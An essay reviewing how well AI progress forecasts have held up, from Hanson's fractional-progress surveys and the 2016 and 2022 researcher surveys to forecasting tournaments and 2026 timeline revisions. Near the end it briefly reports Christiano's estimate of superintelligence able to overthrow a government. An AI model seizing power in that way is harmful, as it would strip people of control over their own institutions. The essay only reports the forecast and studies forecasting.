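Robin Hanson based a forecast directly on the gap. In 2012 he started asking people who had worked in a branch of AI for 20 years how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed 5–10% for his own former field, reasoning with probabilities, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At 5% every 20 years, covering the whole distance would take 400 years, and at 10% it would take 200. Hanson concluded that at such rates AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps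 many centuries.

Hanson kept asking people he met at talks and workshops until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers, which varied a lot between fields. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, were already better than people 20 years earlier. Hanson asked about each field as it had been defined 20 years before, so that nobody could redefine it around the parts that had gone well.

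AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned these answers into a median wait of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces that number. At 5% every 20 years, the full distance takes 400 years, and subtracting the 20 already past and the 8 from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. AI Impacts then applied the same arithmetic to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who had answered a similar question about their own fields.

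| Who answered | Number of people | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's acquaintances, 20 years or more in their field | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

People who had spent longer in their field gave answers that implied a longer wait. Accelerating progress would explain this better than pessimism among veterans, because in the same 2016 survey, seniority made no clear difference when researchers directly estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Suppose a field is 10% of the way to human ability and that percentage has doubled every five years, so it was 5% five years ago and about 0.6% twenty years ago. Someone who joined five years ago has seen the field cover about 5% of the distance that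 remained then, and at a steady rate the rest would take another 90 years. Someone who joined twenty years ago has seen it cover about 9%, which implies another 192 years. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human ability in less than 17 years.

Some of the individual forecasts have held up better than others. Cardie's 20% estimate implied that language processing would reach human level in about 2093, but as of late 2026, language models seem very unlikely to need another 67 years to use language as well as people do. Dollar's estimate for grasping looks less wrong, since robots still struggle with housework. Hanson's method also treats each field as progressing separately, whereas language models improved translation, tutoring, programming and question answering at the same time.

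### Steady or compounding progress

If progress compounds, going from 5% to 100% takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, doublings. That is about 86 years at 20 years per doubling, or about 9 at two years per doubling. An expert's answer of 5% could therefore mean a wait of 380 years, 86 years or 9 years, depending on an assumption the expert never stated.

Straight-line forecasts can be badly wrong when growth compounds, as it does with savings. A dollar that grows by 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion. An investor who extrapolated in a straight line from the first billion would expect the next nine billion to take almost 2,000 years.

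The growth in AI's inputs is a good reason to doubt that its progress is steady. Computing power for AI research increased roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's first answers. If the field needs the same growth for every further 5%, then 372 more years of progress would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶ (1,000 to the power of 372 ÷ 20). That is far more computing than evolution, an undirected process, needed to produce human beings. So either the later steps must need much less growth in computing power, or the experts' percentages do not measure distance in the way the method requires.

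Perhaps nobody would know how to build AGI even with unlimited computing power. The 372-year estimate would still be unreliable, because the share of the distance covered since 1992 is very weak evidence of when anyone will have the missing ideas.

The case for compounding also has a weak point, because nobody has measured the doubling time. Hanson's respondents disagreed about whether progress was speeding up. Of the nine who commented, four said it was, three said the pace was unchanged and two said it was slower, while in the 2016 survey 67% said it was faster. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that researchers who expect steady doubling may not call it acceleration. She had noticed that AI researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years when asked for a date, even though fields had apparently covered only 5–10% of the distance in twenty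 years. She thought the questions about dates and distance might both be too hard for the answers to mean anything.

### Predictions about single tasks

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but predictions about narrower tasks can be checked sooner. When Yudkowsky asked a conference panel what AI would not be able to do within two years, two people eventually answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" has to mean the trophy. The best systems at the time scored between 50% and 60%, barely better than guessing, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80–90%.

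The prediction about Winograd schemas held for the two years it covered. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% just after that, in February 2019, and another language model reached 90% by the end of the year. The same prediction over three years would have been wrong, though the task with the dishes has proved harder for AI.

A much larger set of predictions comes from the 2016 survey. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared their answers with what had happened and with the answers to a 2022 survey that used the same questions. By his dates, AI had reached 11 of the milestones. Six came earlier than the 2016 median forecast, two in the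 forecast year, and three up to a year late. Five more were overdue.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
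| Write code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 forecasts looked excellent in 2023, but they look worse now because of the last row. The researchers expected theorem proving to take 50 years, and it took 10. They also expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051. Systems able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, seem very unlikely to struggle with that contest. AI therefore reached the milestones that looked furthest away in 2016 before some that looked close, such as laundry.

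The 2022 survey did much worse on the easier milestones. Respondents expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones, for which the median forecasts had ranged from four to ten years. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order, so their sense of which tasks were nearly within reach barely helped predict which would come next.

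Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If "six years" is a natural way of calling something hard but possible, researchers will say it in both 2016 and 2022, and one group will look prescient and the other foolish. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had given the same number of years both times.

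Medians also make the researchers look more united than they were. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the spread of some of the 2016 answers. Twenty-six people estimated how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of translating as well as a person, and their answers ranged from 2 to 40, with a median of 7. Estimates for an AI that could explain its moves in a computer game ranged from 2 to 75 years.

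### Forecasting tournaments

Researchers who build AI may not be good at forecasting it, so others have turned to people with a record of accurate predictions. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published professional forecasts for several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

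The next year, a tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to come due. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
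|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Improvements in the same language models lay behind all four errors, so the errors are not independent. They also don't reflect a general pessimism about technology, because the same forecasters expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

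Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The no-change rule would have predicted fast-rising benchmark scores poorly. The trend rule uses the rate of change and ignores how large the remaining gap looks. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

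Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On the fifth, a hacking test called Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch's reviewer read the forecasters' reasons and guessed that some had stressed how hard the benchmark seemed, which amounts to relying on the gap, instead of extending its trend.

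The Forecasting Research Institute runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and others. In its first surveys, experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. This happened in 2026. One early event doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but it fits the pattern of underestimates in earlier surveys. The panel's median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were also low, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions the earlier underestimates when discussing them. But panel members disagreed widely, and the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

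### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence (abilities far beyond those of the best people) during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Their largest error was on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test. They had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, however.

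Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also seen reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, in which case AI might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. But at that year's doubling time of about 135 days, going from two hours to eight takes only about nine months, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours early in 2026. When progress is this fast, a forecast of AI's ability on a given date can be wrong by a factor of three or four and still be off by less than a year.

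Public predictions by famous people have a worse record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent site AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five by September 2026 and marked four wrong. Those four included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Some of its verdicts are also debatable, such as its verdict on whether AI agents "joined the workforce" in 2025, as Sam Altman had predicted.

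Hinton's forecast started from a small gap. AI was already good at reading scans in 2016, and he inferred that it would soon do the radiologist's job. As with self-driving cars, the small gap on the measured part of the job made it easy to overlook a larger gap on the rest.

### The same question in different words

Grace and colleagues asked most of their 2016 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was an even chance within 45 years. They asked the others when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast was an even chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky's essay gives the two figures as 44 and 121.) Grace and colleagues considered the questions logically similar, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

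Other answers in the survey are also inconsistent. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but their median for automating the job of an AI researcher was 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 years and about 124 years. Nobody who had thought this through could hold both views, because AI research consists of tasks. The inconsistency matters more now because many current forecasts depend on AI automating AI research first.

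The wording of the expert panel's questions has also caused problems. In one early question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a forum post, objected that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view, and the three descriptions may have shifted everyone's idea of what was normal.

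The post also objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose volcanologists were asked what share of their colleagues will agree in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Those who think an eruption 51% likely should answer "nearly all of them", and so should those who think it 99% likely. Their answers predict a vote and don't show how likely they think an eruption is. The institute accepted this point and changed its report from saying that the rapid scenario has a 23% chance to saying that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose it.

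Surveys can still show what researchers believe, how widely they disagree and whether their views are shifting. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is well designed for measuring a shift because it returns to the same people. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a repeat of a question about AGI from the previous summer. In the 2022 survey, by contrast, only about 6% of respondents had also taken part in 2016, so some of the difference between the two surveys' results could have come from asking different people.

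Surveying 3,000 researchers instead of 300 would reduce the effect of chance on the average, but it would not correct a mistake that most of them share or supply knowledge that none of them have. The forecasting site Metaculus, which scores its users and gives more weight to the accurate ones, has had a similar problem. Its estimate for one definition of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, rose again, and then dropped sharply around April 2022. Alexander notes that the papers that seem to have caused the second drop mostly confirmed a trend people already knew about. He still thinks such forecasts are better than nothing, partly because people who hear only "we don't know" tend to treat it as support for the date they already favoured.

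### How much weight current forecasts give to present performance

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026 and explained which measurements mattered. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, relied heavily on METR's time horizons. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought automation would require from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

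By August the group had come to prefer estimating how much AI was speeding up programmers and extending that trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough or whether any finite horizon would be.

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%. They now all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is a large change to base mainly on one report, especially since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz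 (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, while others are catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months before.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind just as sharply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that developers were training models on separate skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, which he saw as a sign that they were not close to a system that could learn as people do. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

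Patel (2026) still sees a gap between AI and human ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he answers a reader who uses AI at work and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. But he now thinks AI can do AI research without those abilities, and that this research will then give AI those abilities.

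Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel stresses that models made this progress without being able to ask deep new questions. He argues that AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does, because developers mainly want to know whether a method works. He adds that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most heavily went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 worth in one summer, and that Anthropic says its model Claude leads more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

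Patel gives present performance a lot of weight in one field and very little elsewhere. This is more defensible than averaging across all fields, but the argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof quickly and with little hardware, whereas testing a new training method at full scale can take weeks and a great deal of hardware. The spending figures also measure how much researchers use AI rather than how much they benefit from it.

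Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), the two disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI makes AI research more efficient without extra computing power or new data from the world. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that such a loop will produce about ten years of progress in six months, sometime in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both have seen the same benchmark scores, and neither bases the disagreement on how far today's systems trail people. Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. In an interview the same month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

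Some of these forecasts can be checked soon. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence in 2027 is more likely than not. Erdil expects more modest progress by then, including AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers of 2016 had expected such robots by 2021.
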